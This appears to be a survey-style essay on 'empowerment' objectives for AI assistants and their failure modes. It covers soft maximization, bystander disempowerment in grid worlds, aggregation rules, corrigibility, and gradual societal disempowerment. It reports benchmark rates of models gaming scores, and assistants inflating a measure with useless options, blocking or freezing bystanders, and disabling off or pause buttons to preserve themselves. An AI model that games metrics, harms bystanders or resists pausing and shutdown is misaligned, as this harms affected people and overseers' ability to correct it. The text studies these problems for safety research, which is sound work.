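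A second theorem gives conditions under which any incomplete objective eventually leaves people arbitrarily badly off, whichever features it includes. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to get bad enough to cause that much harm. An empowerment objective includes control and leaves out comfort, honesty and affection. The theorem assumes that the objective rises with each feature it includes, which doesn't exactly fit a measure of control, but time, money and attention spent on producing options can't be spent on other things.

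Current AI systems sometimes try to raise a score without doing the intended work, but how often they do so depends on the setting. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, fourteen models did this in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%), and the highest rate for any one model was 5.3%. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that on very hard programming problems, nearly every model tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out.

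Empowerment is hard to score with a separate grader that the assistant can't influence, because the score comes from the assistant's own observations and its own models of the world and of people.

### Maximizing less strictly

One remedy is soft maximization, in which the assistant chooses higher-scoring actions more often but doesn't always choose the highest. In Heitzig and Potham's version, the probability of an action a in state s is proportional to

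2^(β_r × Q(s, a)),

where Q is the long-term human power, in bits, that the assistant expects after that action. If β_r is zero, the assistant acts at random. If it is infinite, the assistant always takes the action with the best score. A low value means that it will more often do things that really do disempower people. A high value means that it will more often do things that only seem to empower them, because the model is wrong or the measure misses something.

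Suppose an assistant has three options. Doing nothing leaves a person with 2 bits of empowerment, helping them gives them 3, and gaming the measure appears to give them 4.

| β_r | Does nothing | Helps | Games the measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 32% | 45% |
| 1 | 14% | 29% | 57% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 3% | 97% |

Gaming has the higher score here, so no value of β_r makes helping the most likely choice. The 2025 simulation set β_r to 5, at which each extra bit makes an action 32 times as likely. The robot's model in that simulation had little to get wrong, so the robot's success there is almost no evidence of protection from errors in the model.

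Soft maximization works better when harmless actions greatly outnumber harmful ones. If an assistant with a β_r of 5 has 1,000 ways to help that score 3 bits each and one way to game the measure that scores 4, it games the measure only 3% of the time. But if it faces the same choice 100 times, the chance that it does so at least once is 96%. That risk may be tolerable when the result is a bad menu, but it isn't when the harm is irreversible.

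Soft maximization also gives little protection against big errors. Even with a β_r of 0.1, an action that seems to add 20 bits, as the 20 lamps do, is four times as likely as one that adds nothing, while an action that adds one real bit is only 7% more likely. A β_r low enough to make the assistant nearly indifferent to the lamps would also make it nearly indifferent to helping anyone. Soft maximization makes every route less attractive but rules none out, and it helps most with small errors in the stand-in or the model.

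### A floor instead of a target

An assistant could instead pursue some other aim, such as a goal it has inferred, and use human power only to rule actions out. Heitzig and Potham sketch a rule of this kind. For one person, with the parameters η and ρ set to 1, it permits an action only if

E[2^(−L(s′))] ≤ 2^(−I(s)) / (1 − δ).

The left side is the expected total shortage of power after the action, as defined by the long-term measure L. The right side is what that total would be if the person kept their present power I forever. For someone with 3 bits of power and a δ of 0.99, this limit is 12.5.

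This removes the reason to keep adding lamps once the person is safely above the floor. It would also remove much of the reason to interfere with people's habits or beliefs to gain another bit of measured empowerment. That seems substantially better than maximizing, because most of the strange behaviour in this section comes from an assistant that keeps trying to raise the measure without limit.

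But the assistant can still offset real losses with worthless options. If its other aim requires closing off seven of the eight careers, it can install three lamps and report that the person still has 3 bits. A model that overestimates the person's empowerment would also permit actions that it ought to forbid, and a search for the best permitted action will tend to find them. False beliefs remain useful to the assistant whenever they are the easiest way to stay above the floor.

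The level of the floor is also hard to choose. Heitzig and Potham warn that the constraint may be impossible to satisfy. Suppose aging will reduce someone from 3 bits to 2 whatever the assistant does. The total is then 25, twice the limit, and the rule forbids everything, including doing nothing. A floor at today's level would also forbid the assistant from helping with a lasting commitment that reduced the person's options. A lower floor would permit the commitment, but also other losses of the same size.

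### Penalizing false beliefs

In the case of the villagers at the lake, Heitzig and Potham propose penalizing the assistant according to the distance between what people believe about others' behaviour and how others will really behave. The assistant would then lower its score by lying and raise it by sharing what it knows. If villagers think 95% of their neighbours are holding back when the true figure is 60%, they are wrong by 0.80 bits on one common measure of that distance.

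The penalty has to outweigh what the lie achieves, which may be a lot if the lie saves a lake. The assistant also has to supply the true figure from its own behaviour model. If that model wrongly puts the figure at 95%, the assistant will spread the error in good faith without being penalised. The penalty also covers only beliefs about other people, so it would not stop an assistant from hiding a train timetable, and it would not fix the problems with lamps, cameras or faulty estimates.

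### Letting outsiders try to break it

Heitzig and Potham think the most important next step is independent red-teaming, in which people outside the project try to make the system fail. They want it to cover the whole approach, including how the world model learns and who chooses the goals.

Testers could try several of these routes with fairly little effort. They could offer an assistant a box of useless switches, give it a camera that it can turn, or let simulated people change their habits and check whether their choices become more random. In small worlds, they could compare a stand-in for the measure with its exact value, much as Du and colleagues did. Comparing the behaviour model's predictions with what people do would expose some errors that inflate the measure, but only for goals that people actually pursue. Testing for useful falsehoods would be much harder, since these may appear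 only in large groups over a long time.

After red-teaming finds a fault, someone still has to change the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied how well such corrections work. If people can replace the objective at regular intervals, but the machine may waste resources without limit between corrections, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once. If it doesn't waste anything, people can make steady progress by always asking for whatever matters most to them at that moment, until the features included in the objective and those left out matter equally. If the machine can also hold every omitted feature constant, repeated corrections lead to the best possible result, but nobody knows how to make a machine avoid affecting things its designers haven't listed.

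The guarantee of steady progress also requires the machine to change the world slowly relative to how often people can respond. If an assistant installs lamps one at a time, its owner can object before it installs the second, but nobody gets that chance if it reorganizes a city overnight.

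## Whose empowerment counts when several people share the world

An assistant that empowers one person can take options away from others. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms and the best time slots. The manager can meet whenever and wherever they like, but the rest of the team struggles to meet at all. The assistant's designers built it to serve the manager, and its objective doesn't include the team. Most experiments with empowering assistants involve only one person, so they can't reveal this problem.

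### Measuring a bystander's loss

Yang and colleagues call the team's loss *bystander disempowerment*. They measure it by comparing the assistant with a reference assistant in the same surroundings:

D = J(reference) − J(assistant),

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over time with later moments discounted. If D is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander.

Suppose a colleague usually picks among four rooms equally often, which gives them 2 bits of effective empowerment. If the manager's assistant books three of the rooms, the colleague can still hold a meeting but can't choose where, so they lose both bits. The definition can also miss a loss, because a colleague who always books the same room already has zero effective empowerment, and the figure can't fall when the assistant takes that room. Yang and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by estimating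 how much a random move would change where the person ends up.

They also prove that the assistant disempowers the bystander if two conditions hold. First, the assistant chooses actions that raise the user's long-run empowerment and lower the bystander's, both compared with the reference, more often than the reference does. Second, the bystander loses more from those actions than they gain from the rest of the assistant's behaviour. For example, suppose the scheduling assistant takes the last free room ten more times than the reference would, and a colleague loses at least 1 bit of empowerment each time. If the assistant's other actions, such as releasing rooms after cancelled meetings, give back at most 6 bits, the colleague loses at least 4 bits overall.

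This is close to bookkeeping and doesn't predict how often assistants will behave this way, but it shows that the harm depends on both what the assistant chooses and what the surroundings allow. The opportunity for harm is typically a bottleneck, such as a doorway or a last free room, that the assistant can close off for the user's benefit.

### How often it happens in small worlds

To see how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues built *Disempower-Grid*, a set of simulated five-by-five grid worlds. Each contains walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earn a point for reaching their own goal square, then get a new goal elsewhere. Only the assistant can move the boxes that block their way.

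The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. In each layout, they trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment over a three-step horizon and another to help the user reach their goal. They call the second objective goal inference, but according to their appendix this assistant can see the user's goal, so wrong guesses don't explain its results. They measured disempowerment against an assistant that acts at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which each trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

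| What the assistant can do | Maximizes empowerment | Goal inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without having a body | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The standard errors are between 2 and 5 percentage points. In the first two rows, the difference between the objectives could easily be due to chance, but in the last two it is much too large for that.

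Greater ability didn't always increase harm to the bystander. The empowering assistant's rate of harm fell from 56% to 31% when it could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that such an assistant has more ways to help the user, so it less often picks one that hurts the bystander. It also has no body that could block anyone's path.

The definition includes any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small, so an assistant equally likely to help or hurt the bystander would score about 50%. The first two rows are close to that. They show that serving one person often leaves another worse off, but they are weak evidence that the training pushes the assistant in that direction. The 96% result is strong evidence that it does. In the two lowest cases, 27% and 31%, the bystander usually did at least as well as with the random assistant.

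A random assistant also differs from no assistant, because it sometimes frees a trapped bystander by accident and, in the last row, sometimes freezes one. Using a motionless assistant as the baseline would give different figures.

### Blocking, neglect and freezing

Yang and colleagues examined the layouts with the largest losses and found a different cause for each kind of assistant. The assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to reach it. Only the empowering version did this. The assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them to form a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way, though not in every training run.

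In the third case, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The user's goals never appeared in that corner, so the assistant left the box where it was. This counts as disempowerment only because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. The bystander lost more empowerment under goal inference than with an empowering assistant, which has at least some incentive to open the corner to the user.

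Finally, the assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues think that under goal inference the assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal, and freezes the bystander to remove it. The empowering assistant had less reason to freeze anyone because its estimate of the user's empowerment already allowed for some interference by assuming that the bystander moved at random.

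This protection depends on how the assistant models bystanders. Suppose the user can step left, step right or wait, and a bystander stands beside the left-hand square. If the bystander moves into that square first, a user who tries to step left stays put. An assistant that expects the bystander to choose at random among five moves, one of which blocks the square, would calculate that freezing the bystander gains the user about a quarter of a bit of empowerment. If it knows that the bystander is heading for that square, the gain is two thirds of a bit. The bystanders in the experiment did head straight for their goals, so a more accurate model might have made the empowering assistant freeze them more often.

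### Adding the bystander to the objective

An obvious remedy is to count the bystander's empowerment too. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) had proposed a *joint empowerment* objective for groups of machines and tested social empowerment on tasks such as getting three simulated cars to merge without colliding. In Yang and colleagues' version, the assistant maximizes the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment.

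Another test used 110 additional layouts, in which people had to collect a key before entering their goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned less.

That loss isn't necessarily a fault, because when two people need the same room, one has to give way. But it gives buyers a reason to prefer an assistant that serves only them. The joint objective would also be hard to use in a crowd, because the assistant would need to know what each bystander can do.

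Another weakness of a plain sum is that it treats a bit as equally important to everyone. Suppose the user and the bystander have 1 bit each, and locking a door would raise the user to 3 bits but leave the bystander with none. The sum would rise from 2 to 3, so an assistant maximizing it would lock the door.

### A rule for whole populations

Heitzig and Potham propose a rule that refuses this trade. It takes each person's goal-attainment power, in bits, and combines everyone's power into

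P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people, I is a person's power and ξ sets how strongly the rule protects those who have least. Each person adds a shortage to the sum, and the shortage shrinks as their power grows. If ξ is 1, someone with 0 bits adds 1, someone with 1 bit adds ½ and someone with 3 bits adds ⅛. Locking the door would raise the total shortage from 1 to 1.125, so the assistant leaves it open.

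Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from these main requirements:

- P depends on how much power people have, not on who they are.
- P rises whenever anyone gains power, and a person whose power is the same in two situations can't affect which one ranks higher.
- Adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing.
- If a delay makes all goals harder to reach by the same factor, the ranking of situations stays the same.
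- Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P.
- If there is only one person, their power over independent parts of life adds up.

The first three requirements imply a sum with one term per person. The fourth allows three kinds of term: one that grows exponentially with power, one that grows in proportion to it, and one that levels off. Only the last kind satisfies the fifth requirement, and the sixth then fixes the logarithm. Adding up bits fails both the third and fifth requirements, because one extremely powerful person could then make up for any number of people with no power.

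### Protecting a person's last choice

The rule gives special protection to a person's last bit of power, meaning their only remaining choice between two goals. Suppose ξ is 2 and four people have 1 bit each. Each adds a shortage of ¼, so the total is 1. If an assistant takes away one person's last choice, that person alone adds 1, and the other three still add something however powerful they become, so no gain to them can make up for the loss. In general, no gain to up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with 1 bit each can offset such a loss.

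The limit is higher if the others are better off, because they have less shortage left to remove. The table, calculated from the formula, gives the largest number of people whose gains can never make up for one person losing their last bit of empowerment.

| ξ | Others start with 1 bit | Others start with 2 bits | Others start with 3 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 48 |
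| 3 | 7 | 56 | 448 |

Heitzig and Potham connect this to minimal individual rights, which the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura analysed in 1996. The rule is more flexible for people with many options. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 and calculate that taking one option from such a person is acceptable if someone with equally many options gains two, or if someone with twice as many gains five.

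The rule also tends to divide resources equally if each extra share increases a person's power by about as much as the one before, or less. It can favour giving everything to one person when half the resources would be useless to either, as when two people each need a wheelchair and there is money for only one.

But the protection of a person's last bit weakens quickly as the number of other people grows. If ξ is 2, four others who start with 1 bit each can make up for one person's last choice by rising to slightly more than 2 bits each. In a city where a million others have 1 bit each, a gain of about two millionths of a bit per person is enough, so a trivial convenience for the city could outweigh one resident's last choice.

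Protecting that resident against a million others would require a ξ of about 20. The rule's result would then depend almost entirely on the person with least power. It would let half a million people fall from 3 bits to 2 to raise one person from 1 bit to 1.1. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that even their present inequality aversion may seem extreme. A separate ban on taking anyone's last choice would probably work better than a very large ξ, because it wouldn't affect ordinary trade-offs.

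A personal assistant has to favor its owner to be much use to them. If the floor that Heitzig and Potham suggest applied to people's combined power, the manager's assistant could book rooms freely as long as this didn't reduce the total. In a large company, though, small gains for other people could still offset one colleague's loss.

Nobody has shown how the rule works in practice with several people. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 simulation had only one person, so the robot never had to weigh one person's power against another's. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compare power measures only for one robot and one human, and they don't claim that any of the measures would be a safe objective by itself.

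### Births, missing people and groups

Under this formula, each additional person lowers P unless their power is unlimited, because anyone with limited power adds some shortage. If a population doubles and everyone keeps the same power, P falls by exactly 1 bit. An assistant that maximized P would therefore have a reason to discourage births, even of people who would become very powerful. Cannell expected an empowering AI to be less opposed to people having children if it served humanity as a whole, but maximizing P would give such an AI a new reason to oppose it.

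Averaging the shortage over the population would remove this effect, but adding a person with unlimited power would then raise P, which the third requirement forbids. An average also improves when the least powerful people are no longer counted. Heitzig and Potham expect such problems in large populations but don't offer a solution.

They also expect that deciding who counts as human will be difficult. Anyone left out of the sum is in the same position as the bystander in the grid, and people can be left out by accident. For example, a robot's sensors might fail to recognize a crawling child as a person.

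People included in the sum may still not count equally. Heitzig and Potham keep each capability between 0 and 1, so nobody can dominate the total by wanting something very intensely, as can happen when a rule adds up satisfaction. But the assistant's model might represent an office worker's possible goals in fine detail and a farmer's in a few broad categories. The office worker would then appear more powerful and receive less help.

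Adding up individuals' power also misses power that people have only as a group. A single voter rarely decides an election, so abolishing elections would barely reduce any one voter's measured power. The measure could even count abolition as an improvement. If two parties are equally likely to win, and the only goals counted are a win for one or the other, fixing the result in advance raises each voter's goal-attainment power by 1 bit, because the measure scores a certain outcome above a random one. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could measure the power of every group instead, but 20 people can form more than a million groups.

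Assistants that infer goals also have to weigh people against each other. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a robot that serves several people who want different things. They point out that impossibility theorems about voting apply to this situation, which suggests that people may try to mislead the robot about what they want. In one of their games, people first reveal their preferences by choosing among options, and the robot then maximizes the sum of everyone's payoffs. To mislead the robot, a person has to choose worse options, and the paper explores how far this discourages deception.

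An assistant that ignores people's actual goals gives them no reason to lie about those goals. But Heitzig and Potham's rule favors helping people with less power, so someone could gain by pretending to be clumsy or badly informed.

### Turning the objective against people

Yang and colleagues gave the user and the bystander equal weight in their joint objective, but they note that there is no correct answer to who should come first. Whoever runs an assistant can choose other weights. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* notes that its method can easily be adapted to empower one chosen person, and urges care because power has historically been unequal. It also warns that changing a sign would make the assistant minimize a person's empowerment, which people could use to handicap their political opponents.

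Game designers have already tried the reversed objective, minimizing the player's empowerment. Guckelsberger and colleagues built an enemy character that found ways to cause harm that nobody had programmed. In one level, the player walked past arrow turrets while the enemy stood behind a wall, next to the switches that fired them. The enemy triggered the turrets that would hit the player.

The weights also determined how aggressive the enemy was. When its own power and the player's weakness had equal weight, an enemy that could shoot stayed in its own area and killed the player only if they entered it. When the player's weakness counted for much more, the enemy hunted the player down. Like a helpful assistant that works without a list of goals, a hostile one of this kind needs no list of harms and doesn't have to know what its target wants, because it can try to block everything.

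It is uncertain how much this adds to existing dangers. People can reverse many other objectives too, and a government that wants to hold back its opponents can already freeze their bank accounts. A machine that minimizes empowerment would also face the same practical obstacles as one that maximizes it, including the need to predict the effects of its target's possible actions.

A less visible kind of misuse seems more likely, because it doesn't require changing the objective's sign. The manager's assistant harmed the team because its objective left them out. An organization that wanted to weaken a group could deliberately leave it out of the objective and call the harm a side effect of good service. Yang and colleagues' measure could help expose this, since a bystander's loss can be calculated without knowing anyone's intentions. But the result would depend on the reference assistant, and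 the organization would have reason to argue for one that made its assistant look harmless.

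## Whether people stay in charge of the machine and of their future

An assistant that takes everyone's empowerment into account may still not leave people in charge. Being in charge can mean that the machine obeys people and stops when told to, that people's options don't depend on its goodwill, or that people jointly decide where their society goes. A household robot may obey every order while its owner forgets how to cook, and a country full of obedient robots may still change in ways that none of their owners chose.

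### Checking an order before obeying it

Heitzig and Potham worked out, for small models, how a robot that maximizes goal-attainment power would respond when someone gives it an order. Their objective does not explicitly include obedience.

In one model, a person wants the robot to do either A or B, the action is final, and the person gives the wrong order with probability ε. Before they begin, the robot commits itself to act only after it has heard the same order k times in a row. If the orders conflict, the count starts again. The person's capability for the action they want is

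C = γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ[1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ]),

where γ is the discount for each step of delay and the square bracket is the chance that the orders conflict. The table shows the results for a 10% error rate and a discount of 0.99.

| Orders needed | Chance of the right action | Average steps | Capability | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 1.0 | 0.891 | 0.67 bits |
| 2 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 0.964 | 0.89 bits |
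| 3 | 99.9% | 4.1 | 0.958 | 0.88 bits |
| 4 | 99.98% | 6.1 | 0.941 | 0.82 bits |

The robot therefore asks for confirmation once and then acts. In the 2025 paper by Heitzig and Potham it asks twice, but the 2026 formula gives two orders in total, the original and one confirmation. The second order cuts mistakes from one in ten to about one in eighty. A third would remove most of the remaining mistakes, but the harm from the delay would outweigh the benefit.

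According to the formula, the robot obeys at once if the person errs only 1% of the time, but requires three orders before acting if they err 30% of the time. If they err almost half the time, the number drops back to two, because the person would too often contradict a correct order when asked to confirm it. A robot that maximizes channel capacity would never ask for confirmation, since capacity doesn't account for human mistakes.

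The model leaves out how much a mistake would matter. Whether A and B were two kinds of tea or two treatments for an illness, the robot would ask equally often. The proof also covers only a robot that cares about the person's power at the present moment. A robot that cares about later moments has another reason to wait, because the person keeps the choice until the robot acts. Heitzig and Potham expect it to obey eventually, since otherwise the person could never reach the goal. In the model, the robot's commitment guarantees that it will, but without a commitment, a patient robot might always find it slightly better to ask again than to act.

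### Promises that help people plan

Suppose a robot has two unlabelled buttons. It makes coffee if someone presses the left one and tea if they press the right one, but nobody knows this, so a person who wants coffee gets it half the time. Their channel capacity is already 1 bit because the buttons work, but their goal-attainment power is −1 bit, the same as if the drink were chosen at random. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, their power rises to 1 bit.

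Heitzig and Potham prove a general version of this. The robot works out what it would do if it made no promises and then promises to do exactly that. Its behaviour stays the same, but the person knows what to expect, so they can pursue every goal at least as well as before, and usually better. Salge and Polani had to add a separate term to make a robot respond reliably to people, whereas here the incentive comes from the measure of power itself. The proof assumes one perfectly rational person, a robot that always takes the highest-scoring action, and a promise that the robot can't break.

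A complicated plan is too long to explain, so Heitzig and Potham also consider a robot with a limited number of buttons. The robot would sort the person's possible goals into one group per button, find the best behaviour for each group, move each goal to the group whose behaviour serves it best, and repeat until the groups stop changing. The person could then choose only among the behaviours the robot had assigned to the buttons, and someone with an unusual goal may find that none of them suits it.

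### Pausing the robot and destroying it

AI safety researchers have long asked whether an AI would let people switch it off. Heitzig and Potham study this question with a robot that has two buttons. One pauses the robot until someone presses the button again, and the other destroys it. The robot can enable or disable either button. A working button gives the person an extra choice, which adds 1 bit of power. But when the robot is paused or destroyed, the person loses its help.

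For most settings of the model, the robot enables the pause button and disables the destroy button, because destruction, unlike a pause, is permanent. It also disables the pause button if it expects people to pause it too often or if its help is too valuable.

In the paper's numerical example, the robot's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100, and the robot permits pausing if it expects people to pause it less than about one step in 11. In this example, the shortage of power shrinks in proportion to 1/I, but in the paper's main formula it halves with every bit. The table uses the main formula, with ξ and η set to 1 and a discount of 0.99.

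| Bits of power the robot's help adds | Robot permits pausing if it expects to spend less than this share of time paused |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | No limit |
| 2 | 34% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

The limits for the destroy button are much stricter. When the help adds 3 bits and the robot expects to spend 5% of its time paused, it enables the destroy button only if it estimates the chance of destruction at less than about one in 2,000 per step.

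The more useful the robot is, the less pausing it accepts. It also resists most when people most want to pause it, because it counts frequent pauses as lost help and not as a sign that something is wrong. A robot that overestimates its own usefulness would resist even more. Designers could put the pause button out of its reach, but the robot would still have a reason to get to the button or to talk people out of using it.

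Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to be corrigible, but they acknowledge that it may refuse to let people destroy or even pause it. A robot that decides when people may stop it is corrigible only in a weak sense.

### Making correction the whole aim

An earlier paper by Potham and Harms, *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), proposes a more direct approach. The AI's only aim would be to empower a particular person or group, the *principal*, to understand, guide, correct and shut down the AI itself.

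Potham and Harms's proposal is still a kind of empowerment, but only of the principal's power over the AI. Under Heitzig and Potham's objective, the robot protects itself because losing it would make people less able to reach their goals. Under Potham and Harms's proposal, a principal who presses the off switch is using their power. The AI maintains itself only so that the principal has a working tool, and an order to shut down overrides this.

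Short stories that could help train a language model illustrate the idea. In one, the AI finds the refrigerator door open. The principal can always warm the food later but can't save it once it has spoiled, so the AI closes the door and tells them. In another, the principal orders the AI to throw out everything in the pantry, and it takes the usable cans to a food bank. This counts as a failure because the AI put another aim above the order.

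In another story, the principal asks for a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the AI refuses and offers accurate history instead. This also counts as a failure. Potham and Harms therefore call for certified principals, audits, and technical limits that block certain harmful actions whatever the principal says. The limits seem necessary, but each is an exception to the single aim. Full obedience also gives the principal great power over everyone else, a problem that Heitzig and Potham try to solve with their rule for populations.

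Potham and Harms suggest that corrigibility might reinforce itself. A nearly corrigible AI would try to help its principal find and correct its remaining faults, so small errors in training would shrink. If true, this would be a large advantage over an empowerment objective, where a robot with a faulty measure has a reason to keep people from changing the measure. But their paper sets out a research programme and has no results. In an interview Wilbin recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal.

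*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) keeps the AI's existing goal but changes how it scores its actions. The AI predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent all changes to its goal without giving up any reward, and picks the action with the highest prediction. Preventing a change then gains it nothing, because the score already assumes that the change won't happen. The method led to corrigible behaviour in grid worlds and in language models that were given it in their instructions. Designers could in principle apply it to an empowerment objective, which would remove the robot's reason to disable its buttons while keeping its goal of widening people's options.

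### Options that depend on goodwill

Even an obedient assistant can end up with far more power than the people it serves. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that does research and shares all its findings. If only the robot can understand some of them, it gains more power from the work than anyone else. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem when people gain power too.

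In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people aren't free merely because nobody is getting in their way. A slave with a kind master may do as they please for years, but only because the master allows it. Pettit calls this *domination*, meaning that someone has the power to interfere in another person's choices at will, whether or not they use it. On this view, which has roots in the Roman republic, freedom is the absence of domination.

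Suppose two people each live in a house with eight locked rooms. One has the keys, and the other has to ask an assistant, which always opens whichever door they choose. Both people have 3 bits of empowerment, whether it is measured by channel capacity or by goal-attainment power, because both measures depend on what the assistant will actually do. If the assistant stopped cooperating, the person with the keys would still have 3 bits and the other would have none. By Pettit's test, only the person with the keys is in control.

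Pettit accepts some kinds of dependence on the powerful. A government that taxes people doesn't dominate them if they can control how it taxes them. Likewise, someone who can overrule, replace or switch off their assistant is much less at its mercy. This makes the disabled buttons look worse, because a robot that disables its off switch to protect a person's options lets them keep those options only as long as it chooses.

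People who rely on an AI assistant may depend on the goodwill of the company that runs it, even if the machine is perfectly reliable and has no will of its own. Relying on an assistant differs from relying on a bridge because the company can change what the assistant does overnight.

The 2025 measure by Heitzig and Potham has part of what a test for domination would need, because it assumes that people plan for the worst the robot hasn't ruled out. A stricter measure would also assume that worst case when calculating people's actual chances of reaching their goals. This would give a robot strong reasons to make binding commitments and hand over control. But the measure would be very harsh, since anyone living near a capable robot that had made no commitments would appear to have almost no power.

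### Planning for the assistant's own failure

Heitzig and Potham propose a milder fix for people's dependence on the robot. Designers would have the robot's world model include a small chance at each step that the robot stops working, temporarily or for good. This chance should exceed 1 minus the robot's discount factor, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it would be over 1% per step. The robot would then expect to fail soon enough that it takes this into account in its plans.

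Suppose an assistant can either run someone's household or teach them to run it themselves. Running it gives the person 5 bits of power while the assistant works but leaves them with 1 bit if it fails. Teaching gives them 4 bits either way. If the assistant's estimated chance of failure is zero, it takes over the household. With Heitzig and Potham's cautious way of handling uncertainty (η and ρ set to 1), it teaches instead once that chance exceeds one in 15.

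They also suggest modeling a chance that the robot becomes permanently corrupt and then works to reduce human power. If a corrupt assistant would leave an untrained person with 0 bits but couldn't take away a trained person's skills, the assistant prefers to teach once the chance of corruption exceeds 1 in 31.

This comes closer to Pettit's idea, because the robot now has a reason to give people options they would keep even if it betrayed them. It should also make the robot more likely to leave the destroy button on, since destroying a corrupt robot would protect people. Heitzig and Potham's analysis of the buttons doesn't include this possibility, so the size of the effect is unknown.

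The designers would have to choose the probabilities, which may not match the real ones. If the chosen probabilities are too low, the robot lets people become dependent on it. If they are too high, it may refuse to do things that people would happily leave to it, for example by teaching accounting to someone who only wants help with their taxes.

### Losing society while gaining options

People could also lose control of their societies even if no machine disobeys. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to run them. Pay for human work has made up around 60% of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can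 refuse to fire on a crowd.

If AI can do the work people now do more cheaply, companies and states will depend less on people. A company that insists on close human oversight loses customers to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps people in its bureaucracy and army falls behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and so have less need to give citizens a say.

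Fixing one system can put more strain on another. If people lose their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living at a time when it no longer needed their taxes.

The outcome could be mild or severe. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich or become richer, but their share of influence over the economy, culture and government shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet even basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

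Measures of individual empowerment would fall sharply under absolute disempowerment, so an assistant with a long horizon and a good world model would have a reason to oppose it. But these measures could miss relative disempowerment completely. Suppose a generous state income raises the number of outcomes a person can bring about from 8 to 64. Their empowerment doubles from 3 bits to 6, even if nothing they do affects how the state spends the rest of its money. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways can express themselves more fully than ever before but have little influence in the countries around them.

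Assistants that empower individuals could even speed up the process. A shopkeeper's assistant might take over the bookkeeping, which saves the shopkeeper money and gives them more options, but the bookkeeper loses a client. If every business does the same, bookkeepers lose their livelihoods and some of their political influence, even though each assistant empowered its own user. An assistant that also counted the bookkeeper's power would take the loss into account, but refusing to help would achieve little if the shop next door used a different assistant.

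Kulveit and colleagues want to strengthen people's influence, and they suggest, among other things, AI delegates that argue for a person's interests and can keep up with faster competitors. Such a delegate would resemble an empowering assistant. But they don't think making it easier for individuals to exert influence is enough. A direct democracy, for example, might serve its citizens worse in the long run, because the state would be more exposed to harmful shifts in culture. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

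The likelihood of this scenario is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI, but voters who lose their jobs may well interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the more a restriction costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and that countries that hold back may lose ground to those that don't. This is a serious difficulty for any single country, but it doesn't rule out countries agreeing on limits together.

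### What people already hand over to chatbots

*Who's in Charge?* looks for disempowerment in everyday chatbot use. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of the *Gradual Disempowerment* researchers, worked on it with two researchers at Anthropic. They examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a scale from none to severe, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

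By their definition, a conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less faithful to their values. This differs from counting a person's options. Someone who sends whatever message the chatbot drafts could still have written their own, so their channel capacity hasn't changed.

A single conversation rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They separately counted conversations that showed signs of actual harm.

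| What the conversations contained | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable | About 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
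| The same, in conversations about health, or about society and culture | About 5% each |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

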